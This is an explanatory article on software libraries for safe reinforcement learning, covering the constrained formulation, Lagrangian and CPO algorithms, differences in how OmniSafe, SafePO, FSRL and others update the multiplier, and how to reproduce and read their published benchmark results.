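# Software libraries for safe reinforcement learning: OmniSafe, SafePO and others

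## What a safe RL library does, and OpenAI's first one

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called reward after each step, and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds stated limits on harm by also requiring the agent to keep a second number, called cost, under a ceiling. A safe RL library implements algorithms for this problem, along with the code that every experiment needs, such as the training loop, the neural networks and the logging. Researchers mostly use these libraries for baselines, the standard algorithms they compare new ones against.

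Many conventions in today's libraries date from 21 November 2019, when OpenAI released a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym and a small code base called safety-starter-agents. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed a standard formulation of the problem and a way to score solutions.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

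PointGoal1, one of the easier Safety Gym tasks, illustrates the problem. A small robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat floor. It earns reward for approaching a goal circle and for entering it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive straight through, but each step inside one adds 1 to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual cost limit is 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards.

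The quickest way to a goal often crosses a hazard, and an agent that learns from reward alone will take that route. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained such an agent on their version of this task. After training, its cost was about 48 per episode, nearly twice the limit.

The formal name for the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the form that the 2019 experiments used, it reads:

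$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the end of the episode and d is the cost limit. The 𝔼 stands for an average over many episodes, so a policy that meets a limit of 25 can still go far past it in a particular episode. Stricter versions limit the cost in the worst few per cent of episodes or in every state, but most benchmark results refer to the average. The experimenters choose the number 25 themselves, because Safety Gym reports costs and leaves the limit to the user.

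Ray and colleagues gave two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent stays unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that yields a safe final policy gives no control over what happens during training, when a real robot would be moving erratically.

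Constrained RL still requires a correct definition of harm. Critics object that someone has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an agent that behaves badly while keeping its cost low. Ray and colleagues replied that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over from one job to the next better than a reward for assembling widgets. The issue does not arise in the benchmark tasks, whose costs are simple hand-written indicators.

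### Two ways to respect the limit

Most algorithms in these libraries start from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard RL algorithms that limit how far the policy changes in one update but don't account for cost.

The simpler way to add a constraint is to adjust the penalty during training. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary RL sets the fine before training, so reckless driving remains profitable if trips pay well enough. Constrained RL instead sets an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it.

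The fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. After each batch of experience, the algorithm measures the average cost per episode and adjusts λ in proportion to the gap between that cost and the limit. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 raises λ and a measured cost of 10 lowers it, though never below zero. The policy update then tries to maximize reward minus λ times cost. PPO and TRPO with this addition are called PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag.

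The method's weakness is that λ reacts late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that λ is in effect a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ rises for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost comes back under. The policy then overcorrects, cost drops well below the limit, λ falls, and cost rises again. In one of the paper's runs with a four-legged robot, cost and λ oscillated throughout training. The paper's remedy is to make λ also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

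Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, sets up a small constrained problem at every update instead of carrying a penalty over from the previous one. Among the policies close to the current one, it looks for the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with local approximations, solves the simplified problem analytically, and then shortens the step if a check shows that it went too far. In theory, every iteration nearly satisfies the limit, which the Lagrangian methods don't guarantee. In practice, this depends on the approximations, which involve inverting a very large matrix and, as Ji and colleagues note, sometimes produce a bad update.

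### Why the code is harder to get right

PPO and TRPO normally train a critic alongside the policy, a network that estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from a given state. The algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Safe RL needs a second critic that estimates future cost. OmniSafe, a later and much larger library from Peking University, includes both critics as standard parts of its model (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, *OmniSafe*, 2024). Each calculation that feeds the reward critic then has a counterpart for cost, and a mistake in the cost calculation may not show up in the reward curve.

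The changing multiplier λ makes PPO-Lag harder to debug. A long fall in reward is a warning sign in ordinary RL, where the objective is fixed. PPO-Lag's objective changes after every batch, so falling reward may come from a bug or from λ penalizing constraint violations as intended.

Comparing two results requires looking at both reward and cost. A bug that loses part of the cost signal will usually raise reward, which looks like progress if one checks only reward. An agent that hardly moves has a very low cost but no reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps to it. Between two agents that keep to it, one ranks higher if it does better on reward or on cost during training and no worse on the other. This rule is sensible but strict, and their results have to be read with it in mind.

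### Safety Gym and the starter agents

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point is the robot described above, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are to go to a series of goals (Goal), press a series of buttons (Button) or push a box to a series of goals (Push). Each of the nine combinations has three levels. Level 0 has no constraints and is for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 benchmark environments and add unsafe elements, which are sparse in level 1 and dense in level 2. These elements include hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

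safety-starter-agents was the code that OpenAI had used for its own experiments on these tasks. Accounts of its contents differ slightly. Ji and colleagues credit it with four classical algorithms in their OmniSafe paper, without listing them. The 2019 experiments used five (PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO), and a summary of the repository, sourcepulse's *safety-starter-agents*, lists the same five plus experimental versions of SAC and SAC-Lagrangian. SAC, or Soft Actor-Critic, is an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it reuses old data. Five is the better count for the supported algorithms.

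All five are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Ray and colleagues observed that such an algorithm has to keep running into hazards to keep learning about them, so there is a limit to how far the harm done in training can be reduced.

OpenAI kept its PPO implementation simple. It did not normalise observations or rewards (rescale them to a standard range), and it left out a common technique for limiting changes to the critic. It relied on early stopping, which ends the repeated updates on a batch once the policy has changed enough. According to sourcepulse, the aim was to make the algorithms easy to compare, even if each one learned somewhat more slowly. Ray and colleagues found that some Safety Gym observations took on large values despite their efforts to prevent this, and suggested that rescaling might help. Differences between these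 baselines and the results of a library that does normalise may therefore come from the implementation as well as the algorithms.

The other settings depended on the robot. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, and Doggo trained for 100 million in batches of 60,000. A batch of 30,000 steps holds 30 episodes, so on the smaller robots λ could be adjusted about 330 times, each time based on an average over 30 episodes.

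### What the 2019 experiments found

The paper reported three measures: the final policy's reward per episode, its cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. It included the cost rate because a policy that ends up safe can have been very unsafe during training. The paper acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly around the limit can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

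To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each measure by the result of unconstrained PPO. For final cost they counted only the part above the limit, so a violation of 0.5 means half of PPO's excess. These are the averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds (separately randomised runs) for each:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final violation | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
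| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO scored far higher on reward than the Lagrangian methods. But it removed only about two fifths of the excess cost, while they removed about 98%, so the paper's ranking rule places CPO last of the three. The result contradicted the 2017 CPO paper. Achiam was the first author of that paper and an author of this one, so a rival's careless implementation cannot explain the finding. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes Safety Gym as the benchmark that exposed CPO's limits and prompted the later work on better multipliers.

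Saying that Lagrangian methods beat CPO overstates their success, because they kept to the limit by giving up between two thirds and three quarters of PPO's reward. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lag had a normalised reward of 0.0 and TRPO-Lag 0.054. The robot was safe there because it had not learned to do the task. CPO earned 0.552 on the same environments, but with a larger violation than unconstrained PPO. TRPO-Lag did better on the Point environments, where it reached 0.565 with almost no violation.

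Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for CPO's failure and inferred that their tasks were harder than those used in 2017. Some of the difference from the 2017 results may come from the set-up. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned against treating the results as the best that class could achieve, and their version of CPO lacked a learned failure predictor that the original had used. Peking University's later reimplementation brought CPO closer to the limit on several navigation tasks, which also suggests that the 2019 results reflect the implementation as much as the method.

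### Why it went out of use

OpenAI archived both repositories, with a notice that it expected no updates. The starter agents run on TensorFlow 1, a version of Google's machine-learning framework that has been deprecated for years. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for safe driving, criticized "the previous code-base" for having only older baselines, tightly entangling its modules and using a deprecated version of TensorFlow. It did not name the code, but the description fits OpenAI's.

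The tasks aged as well, because Safety Gym reaches its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a Python package called mujoco-py, whose support ended after 2021. According to Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*, a copy of the successor project's documentation, Safety Gym depends on a mujoco-py version from October 2019. The package also needs particular versions of the GCC compiler, so a newcomer could spend a lot of time on setup before training anything.

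Safety-Gymnasium, Peking University's replacement for Safety Gym, calls MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. Its developers fixed bugs and added two robots (Racecar and Ant), camera input and support for several agents at once. They also added new tasks, including a set in which standard simulated walkers must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. An environment now returns cost as a separate value at each step, whereas Safety Gym put it in a dictionary of extra information. The familiar tasks remain under similar names (Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 became SafetyPointGoal1-v0), but they differ slightly because Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from shaking. A score from a Safety Gym paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for a Safety-Gymnasium experiment, and the old algorithm has to be rerun on the new version of the task.

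## Choosing a library: algorithms and code design

Six libraries cover most current needs in safe RL. Peking University developed OmniSafe and SafePO, and released SafePO with Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) and its companion OSRL (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning, 2023). *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), from another Carnegie Mellon team, presents a library with its own robots and tasks. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) introduced 16 tasks that run on the free PyBullet physics engine. Gronauer tested them with a separate code base, RL-Safety-Algorithms. The counts below exclude algorithms that ignore cost.

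| Library | Algorithm families | Safe algorithms | Framework | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | On-policy, off-policy, model-based, offline | 32 variants | PyTorch | Safety-Gymnasium, custom environments |
| SafePO | On-policy, single-agent and multi-agent | 10 | PyTorch | Safety-Gymnasium, including its robot-hand tasks |
| FSRL | On-policy, off-policy | 7 | PyTorch and Tianshou | Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium |
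| OSRL | Offline | 5, plus 3 imitation methods | PyTorch | DSRL datasets and environments |
| GUARD | On-policy | 7 | PyTorch | Its own MuJoCo suite |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | On-policy | 4 | PyTorch | Bullet-Safety-Gym |

### Which library suits which project

OmniSafe is the natural choice for comparing a new algorithm with many existing ones on Safety-Gymnasium. It is also the only one of the six with model-based algorithms, which learn to predict how the environment will respond and use those predictions to choose actions. Ji and colleagues test it on Linux with Python 3.8 to 3.10 and do not officially support Windows.

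SafePO is the only one of these libraries that supports multi-agent work, though it has few algorithms for it. It has MACPO and MAPPO-Lag, which extend CPO and PPO-Lag to several agents that share a reward and have separate cost limits. It also suits anyone who wants to read an algorithm from start to finish or rewrite part of it.

FSRL is a good fit for off-policy work on modest hardware. According to its documentation, most of its algorithms solve a simple task of driving in a circle within ten minutes on four CPUs. Besides Lagrangian versions of the off-policy algorithms SAC and DDPG, it has Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), which the other five libraries lack. CVPO's original repository now directs users to FSRL, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

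FSRL's SAC and DDPG learn from stored experience, but the library updates the Lagrange multiplier λ only from fresh episodes. Its developers found that updating λ from old data could work poorly. A likely reason is that stored episodes contain the costs of earlier policies, so λ would respond to violations that no longer occur under the current policy.

OSRL implements five safe RL algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. Its companion package, DSRL, supplies the datasets and the environments for evaluating the trained policy. Two of the algorithms, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, add a Lagrange multiplier to the offline methods BCQ and BEAR. The others are Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), COptiDICE and the Constrained Decision Transformer, which treats control as a sequence-prediction problem.

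OSRL's three remaining methods imitate the data. One copies every trajectory, one only the safe trajectories and one only those with high reward. They are useful baselines because a more complex offline algorithm should at least outperform copying the safe trajectories. OmniSafe has only three offline algorithms and no imitation baselines, so OSRL is the better starting point for offline learning.

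GUARD is worth considering for methods that correct individual actions. Most algorithms in the other libraries train the policy to be safe and then execute its actions unchanged. GUARD's Safety Layer uses a learned linear model to predict the cost of each proposed action and substitutes the nearest action predicted to be safe. Its Unrolling Safety Layer adjusts the action in small steps that lower the predicted cost. GUARD also includes TRPO-FAC, which replaces the single Lagrange multiplier λ with a network that outputs a different λ for each state.

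Zhao and colleagues built all of GUARD's algorithms on TRPO, with identical network sizes and training procedures. This makes the safety components easier to compare, but GUARD's version of a method may behave differently from the published one if the original used another base algorithm.

RL-Safety-Algorithms has CPO, its variant PCPO, and two multiplier methods, TRPO-Lag and PDO. Today it is mainly used as an independent reference implementation. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with it and OpenAI's starter agents.

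### What the advertised numbers count

The Safety-Gymnasium paper says SafePO has 16 algorithms, but its result tables name only 13. Three of these (PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO) maximise reward alone. The other ten handle cost. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, RCPO, CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS are for single agents, and MAPPO-Lag and MACPO are for multiple agents. The total reaches 16 only with plain policy gradient, natural policy gradient and TRPO, which also ignore cost.

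A copy of SafePO's README, *Safe Policy Optimization*, lists the same ten safe algorithms and also IPPO, another unconstrained one. The list probably hasn't grown since, because PKU-Alignment's *Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) received no new code between March 2024 and a check in May 2025.

OmniSafe's registry, the list of algorithm names a user can run, had 32 safe variants in mid-2025. Twelve of them, including PPOLag, TRPOLag, DDPGLag, TD3Lag and SACLag, share one technique, which adds a multiplier, with or without PID control, to an on-policy or off-policy base algorithm. Another six apply three reformulations of the problem to both PPO and TRPO. Grouped by technique, the registry has about 18 methods, still far more than any other library. The separate variants do matter to someone who already works with a particular base algorithm, such as TD3.

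The README also lists papers that OmniSafe does not implement. Five are unticked: the model-based methods SMBPO and LA-MBDA, the offline methods CPQ and COPO, and Recovery RL, in which a separate policy takes over near danger. The ticks are not fully reliable, since a model-based version of constrained PPO is ticked but has no matching name in the registry. APPO, listed among the latest papers, is also missing from the registry. Anyone planning an experiment around an OmniSafe algorithm should therefore first check that the registry includes it.

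GUARD's figures need similar care. Its eight algorithms include unconstrained TRPO, and the paper lists 11 robots among its contributions but eight in its description of the test suite. In the GUARD paper, Zhao and colleagues criticised Safety-Gymnasium for its limited support of modern safe RL algorithms, but they overlooked SafePO, whose ten safe algorithms came out alongside it.

### One file or many layers

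To change how PPO-Lag combines reward and cost in SafePO, a researcher edits `ppo_lag.py`, which contains the training code and runs directly from the command line. SafePO's *Algorithms Training* confirms this arrangement for both single-agent and multi-agent algorithms. The drawback is that a fix to code repeated across several algorithms must be made in each file. According to the README, SafePO prioritizes readability "at the expense of inheritance and code simplicity".

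However, the files are not completely self-contained. PPO-Lag imports its multiplier from a common module, so changing the multiplier's update rule affects every algorithm that uses it. The 2023 paper is confusing on this point because it describes a single-file style but also describes PPO as inheriting from policy gradient and rewriting only the loss function.

OmniSafe uses inheritance throughout. According to its design principles, someone who understands the policy gradient code can understand PPO by reading one new function. Because the algorithms share code, one correction applies to many of them, but a newcomer may have to read through several classes to find out what PPO-Lag does at a given step.

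OmniSafe also separates the algorithm from its contact with the environment. Ji and colleagues describe a loop in which data pass through several layers:

1. The environment returns an observation, a reward and a cost.
2. A Wrapper handles routine operations such as resetting finished episodes or normalising observations.
3. The Adapter prepares the data in the form that the chosen type of algorithm requires.
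4. The algorithm updates the policy and picks an action.
5. Another Wrapper rescales the action to the range that the environment accepts.

A researcher can thus connect a new environment without editing PPO-Lag, or write a new algorithm without handling resets.

FSRL takes much of this machinery from Tianshou, a general RL library. According to FSRL's *Get Started*, it uses Tianshou's environment, data and buffer modules directly, along with most of its network modules. FSRL's developers modified the policy, trainer, data-collection and logging classes to handle cost. FSRL is easy to extend for anyone who already knows Tianshou, but other users have to learn both libraries. FSRL also depends on a Tianshou interface that its own developers don't control.

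### Turning the cost limit into an observation

Swapping OmniSafe's Adapter can change the problem the agent is solving. A good example is Sauté RL, which Aivar Sootla and colleagues published in 2022. An ordinary CMDP agent doesn't observe how much cost it has already incurred in the current episode. Two robots in the same place receive the same observation even if one has spent no time in hazards and the other has spent 24 steps there. If the cost limit is 25, they should act differently.

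The Sauté Adapter tracks the remaining budget. Ignoring discounting, it scales the episode's starting budget of 25 to 1 and, after each step, subtracts the new cost divided by 25, so ten steps in a hazard reduce the value to 0.6. It appends the result to the observation before passing it to the policy. Once the budget runs out, it replaces the environment's reward with a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

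The result is an ordinary RL problem with one extra input. PPO can solve it without a multiplier because the modified reward already reflects the limit. The policy can learn to cut across a hazard when it has plenty of budget left and go around it when it has little. This combination is called PPOSaute in OmniSafe.

Sauté also applies the limit to each episode, penalising any that exhausts its budget, whereas PPO-Lag only has to meet the limit on average. Sauté will therefore often earn less reward, and comparing the two at the same nominal limit does not test them under the same constraint.

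PPOEarlyTerminated is simpler. It ends the episode when accumulated cost passes the limit, so the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. This works when continuing is worthwhile, but if most steps carry a negative reward, an agent could benefit from breaking the limit to end the episode sooner. Simmer, the third reformulation in the registry, builds on Sauté by adjusting the budget during training.

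### One name, several multipliers

Even PPO-Lag, which most newcomers will try, differs between libraries. All versions increase λ when cost exceeds the limit, but by very different amounts. Suppose the average episode cost is 50, the limit is 25 and λ starts at 0.001.

Plain gradient ascent multiplies the excess of 25 by the learning rate of 0.035 and adds the result, 0.875, to λ, which rises from 0.001 to 0.876. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the same starting value, rate and limit, but SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step this cancels out the size of the violation, so Adam adds about 0.035 whether the cost is 50 or 500, and λ becomes 0.036.

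Stooke and colleagues proposed PID control as a remedy. It adds a proportional term (the current violation) and a derivative term (the rise in cost) to the usual integral term. If λ starts at zero, as it does in FSRL's code, a simplified controller with a proportional gain of 0.1, an integral gain of 0.01 and no derivative term gives λ = 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75.

These values matter because of how λ enters the policy update. SafePO combines two advantages, which measure how much more reward or cost an action brought than expected:

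$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

The division keeps a large λ from inflating the whole update. It also turns λ into a division of weight between reward and cost. Take a shortcut through a hazard that brings one unit more reward and one unit more cost than expected:

| Multiplier rule | λ after one update | Share of weight on cost | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, rate 0.035 | 0.036 | 3% | +0.93 |
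| Plain gradient ascent, rate 0.035 | 0.876 | 47% | +0.07 |
| Simplified PID | 2.75 | 73% | −0.47 |
| FSRL's default PID | 3.76 | 79% | −0.58 |

With Adam, the policy becomes more likely to take the shortcut, almost as if there were no limit. With plain gradient ascent it is nearly indifferent, and with either PID controller it starts avoiding the hazard. If cost stayed at 50, Adam would need 25 updates to reach the value that plain ascent reaches in one. At SafePO's default of 20,000 steps per update, that is 500,000 steps, or 5% of a standard run. Adam may still produce a good final policy, but the agent will incur more cost during training. A learning rate that works with one update rule is also a poor guide to the right rate for another.

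FSRL's default proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1. The derivative term accounts for 2.5 of λ's 3.76 because the controller starts with no history, so the first violation registers as a sudden rise. If the next batch also has a cost of 50, this term vanishes and λ drops to about 1.28, even though the agent is no safer.

OmniSafe (2023) includes a PID controller that reduces such jumps by smoothing the proportional and derivative terms. With the simplified gains above and a smoothing factor of 0.95, only 5% of the first violation would enter the proportional term. λ would be 0.376 instead of 2.75, and the combined advantage would be +0.45, so two controllers with identical gains can push the policy in opposite directions. OmniSafe's controller also has an optional cap on λ that FSRL's lacks.

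The algorithm names don't show these differences. FSRL's `PPOLagrangian` uses PID control and OmniSafe's `PPOLag` does not, so the closest match in OmniSafe is `CPPOPID`. OSRL's BCQ-Lag also uses PID control. A user who wants the classical method in FSRL can set the proportional and derivative gains to zero, which leaves plain gradient ascent.

The documentation is not always clear about which rule is in use. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the formula for plain gradient ascent, but the code uses whichever PyTorch optimiser the `lambda_optimizer` setting names, so the formula is exact only if that optimiser performs plain gradient ascent. The guide's text also places the multiplier update after the policy updates, while its outline of the code places it before them. FSRL clearly updates the multiplier λ first and then uses the new value to train the policy.

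FSRL and SafePO also apply PPO's clipping differently. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. SafePO clips the update after combining reward and cost. FSRL clips only the reward part, so the cost part can keep changing the policy until early stopping ends the update. The two libraries could therefore learn differently even with the same λ.

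Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the success of these methods depends crucially on the multiplier λ. Gronauer's results give some evidence that the update rule for λ matters in practice. Gronauer updated the multiplier with plain stochastic gradient descent in TRPO-Lag and with Adam in PDO. In three of the four Run tasks, where cost rises sharply within a few updates, PDO finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the cost limit and TRPO-Lag at 0.5 to 1.6 times. PDO would overshoot like this if Adam raised its multiplier in small, nearly fixed steps. But the experiment doesn't isolate the optimiser, because PDO also combines the reward and cost gradients in its own way.

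## Running a benchmark and checking the published results

Reproducing one of a library's own scores is a useful check before comparing a new algorithm with the library's baselines. In OmniSafe, PPOLag and CPO on SafetyPointGoal1-v0 are a good test because SafePO's developers published scores for the same task and an outside group later reran PPOLag on it.

### Replicating an OmniSafe score

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* provides a benchmark script and a table of results. The script trains 20 algorithms with five seeds each, for 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, or 10 million steps per run. As printed, it covers only the six velocity robots, under names that lack the "Velocity-v1" ending in the results table. Replicating PointGoal1 means changing the settings in `examples/benchmarks` to something like this:

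```python
eg = ExperimentGrid(exp_name='PointGoal1-Check')
eg.add('env_id', ['SafetyPointGoal1-v0'])
eg.add('algo', ['PPOLag', 'CPO'])
eg.add('train_cfgs:total_steps', [10_000_000])
eg.add('algo_cfgs:steps_per_epoch', [20000])
eg.add('seed', [0, 5, 10, 15, 20])
eg.run(train, num_pool=5, gpu_id=None)
```

This starts ten runs, five at a time. Setting `gpu_id` to `None` keeps them on the CPU, which OmniSafe's developers recommend because they produced their own scores that way. All the published scores use a cost limit of 25. The grid doesn't set this limit, so checking the first run's configuration before leaving the rest to finish will show whether it matches. For a single run, OmniSafe's *Introduction* shows how to train CPO from the command line with `train_policy.py`.

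Running the benchmark takes a modest amount of computing. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised version) reports about 23 CPU core-hours for each OmniSafe run of 35 million steps. At that rate, the ten runs above would take about 65 core-hours.

The scores to match are a reward of 12.96 ± 6.95 and a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99 for PPOLag, and a reward of 20.46 ± 1.38 and a cost of 28.84 ± 7.76 for CPO. They come from ten evaluations of trained policies across several seeds, so they should be compared with evaluations of the saved policies, not with the last point on the training curve. PPOLag's cost varies so much that an average of 15 or 40 in a replication would not contradict the published figure. CPO is the stricter test because its scores vary less.

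### Reading the training curves

Useful plots show reward, cost and the Lagrange multiplier λ against training steps, with a separate curve for each seed and a line on the cost plot at the limit of 25. If one seed settles at a cost of 0 and another at 50, their average is exactly at the limit even though neither run behaved as intended.

In a healthy PPOLag run, cost settles near 25 and λ levels off or falls, perhaps after a few oscillations that get smaller. If the oscillations continue to the end, λ's learning rate is probably too high, although Ji and colleagues warn in the Safety-Gymnasium paper that a low rate slows convergence. With a PID controller, too large a proportional or derivative gain can also cause oscillation.

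A λ that never falls means cost has stayed above the limit. If cost is slowly dropping, the run may only need more time. If cost doesn't respond at all as λ grows, the likely cause is a bug in the code that connects them, such as a sign error or a cost signal that never reaches the policy update. Runs with a cost limit of 0 are an exception, because cost can't go below zero, so under the classical update λ can only rise or stay where it is. *SB-TRPO* (2025) used that limit to rerun SafePO's baselines with five seeds.

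Reward and cost both near zero usually mean that the agent has stopped attempting the task. A high starting value of λ can cause this, but so can a hard task. On DoggoGoal2, SafePO's PPO-Lag earned a reward of 0.06 at zero cost, while PPO earned 42.04. None of SafePO's other safe algorithms earned more than 0.28. Training plain PPO with the same settings helps to locate the problem. If PPO also fails, the fault probably lies in the shared code or settings rather than in the handling of cost.

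### What the two teams claim

The OmniSafe paper reports that its algorithms were tested on Safety Gym and the MuJoCo velocity tasks and that the results were consistent with the original papers. Readers can't check this for the safe algorithms from the online results, which give OmniSafe's scores but not the original ones.

OmniSafe's published results compare its versions of four algorithms that ignore cost with those in two general RL libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO earned the most reward on four of the six velocity tasks, but on HalfCheetah it earned 3,507 against Tianshou's 6,299. These results offer some reassurance about the shared training code, but they don't test the code that handles cost. Differences in settings also complicate the comparison. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* notes that Stable-Baselines3 uses separate settings for each environment,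 whereas OmniSafe uses one set throughout.

The claim about SafePO is easier to test. Ji and colleagues say they followed each original paper strictly and compared their code line by line with well-known implementations where these existed. They also say SafePO matched or beat earlier libraries, and they support this with results on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks.

Their summary figure is average reward, as a share of PPO's, divided by average cost, as a multiple of the limit. The other columns below are calculated from their scores for the individual tasks. Mean excess counts only cost above the limit, so 0.21 means that the excess averages 21% of the limit.

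| Algorithm | Code | Reward-to-cost ratio | Tasks over limit | Mean excess | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.64 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| PPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.41 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.51 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| TRPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.40 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| CPO | SafePO | 0.56 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
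| CPO | safety-starter-agents | 0.27 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.52 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| FOCOPS | Original code | 0.39 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

SafePO has the best ratio for every algorithm, but its versions of PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag break the limit on more tasks than the older code does, and by a larger average amount.

The ratio hides this because it improves when an algorithm reduces a cost that is already within the limit. On HalfCheetah, the cost was 0.04 times the limit for SafePO's PPO-Lag and 0.93 times the limit for the OpenAI code, so both were safe by the benchmark's definition. If SafePO's cost had also been 0.93 times the limit, its overall ratio would have dropped from 0.64 to 0.57, with no change in its reward or in the number of limits it broke. The averaging also lets a very low cost on HalfCheetah offset a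 cost of 1.50 times the limit on PointGoal1.

SafePO's PPO-Lag earns more reward on average than the older code, but only because of the velocity tasks, where it earned 55% of PPO's reward and the older code earned 30%. On the four navigation tasks, the older code earned more reward and stayed further below the limit. It earned 34% of PPO's reward at 0.73 times the limit, while SafePO earned 28% at 0.92 times. The claim that SafePO matches or beats earlier implementations therefore holds for PPO-Lag on the velocity tasks but not on the navigation tasks.

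On CarButton1, the original FOCOPS code had a cost of six times the limit, while SafePO's version had a cost of 1.21 times the limit. SafePO's version is clearly safer on this task. However, such a large gap is hard to explain if SafePO's version is a strict reimplementation, unless the settings differ a lot, and checking code line by line does not guarantee the same behaviour.

### Does the 2019 ranking survive?

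CPO improved the most in SafePO. It exceeded the limit on four tasks, compared with seven in OpenAI's code, and its mean excess fell by about three quarters. Some of its poor results in 2019 therefore probably came from the code or its settings.

Ray and colleagues ranked CPO below both Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, on Safety Gym. That order doesn't hold across SafePO's ten tasks, where TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit on more tasks than CPO. But Safety Gym had no velocity tasks, and CPO did well only on those. It met the limit on all six velocity tasks and on none of the four navigation tasks. On the navigation tasks it exceeded the limit by an average of 52%, compared with about 20% for PPO-Lag and 12% for TRPO-Lag. In SafePO's full results, CPO exceeded the limit on 25 of 40 navigation tasks and PPO-Lag on 15.

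Zhao and colleagues found the same order using GUARD, which has its own code and tasks. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO and its relatives, which kept reward high but were less safe, particularly on robots with many joints. However, Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms. So the 2019 safety ranking still holds for navigation, though by a smaller margin than in the original results, and it does not hold for velocity tasks.

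### OmniSafe's navigation results

OmniSafe's table includes eight navigation tasks, and few of the standard algorithms reliably meet the cost limit of 25 on them. PPOLag's mean cost is within the limit on three tasks, TRPOLag's on two and CPO's on none.

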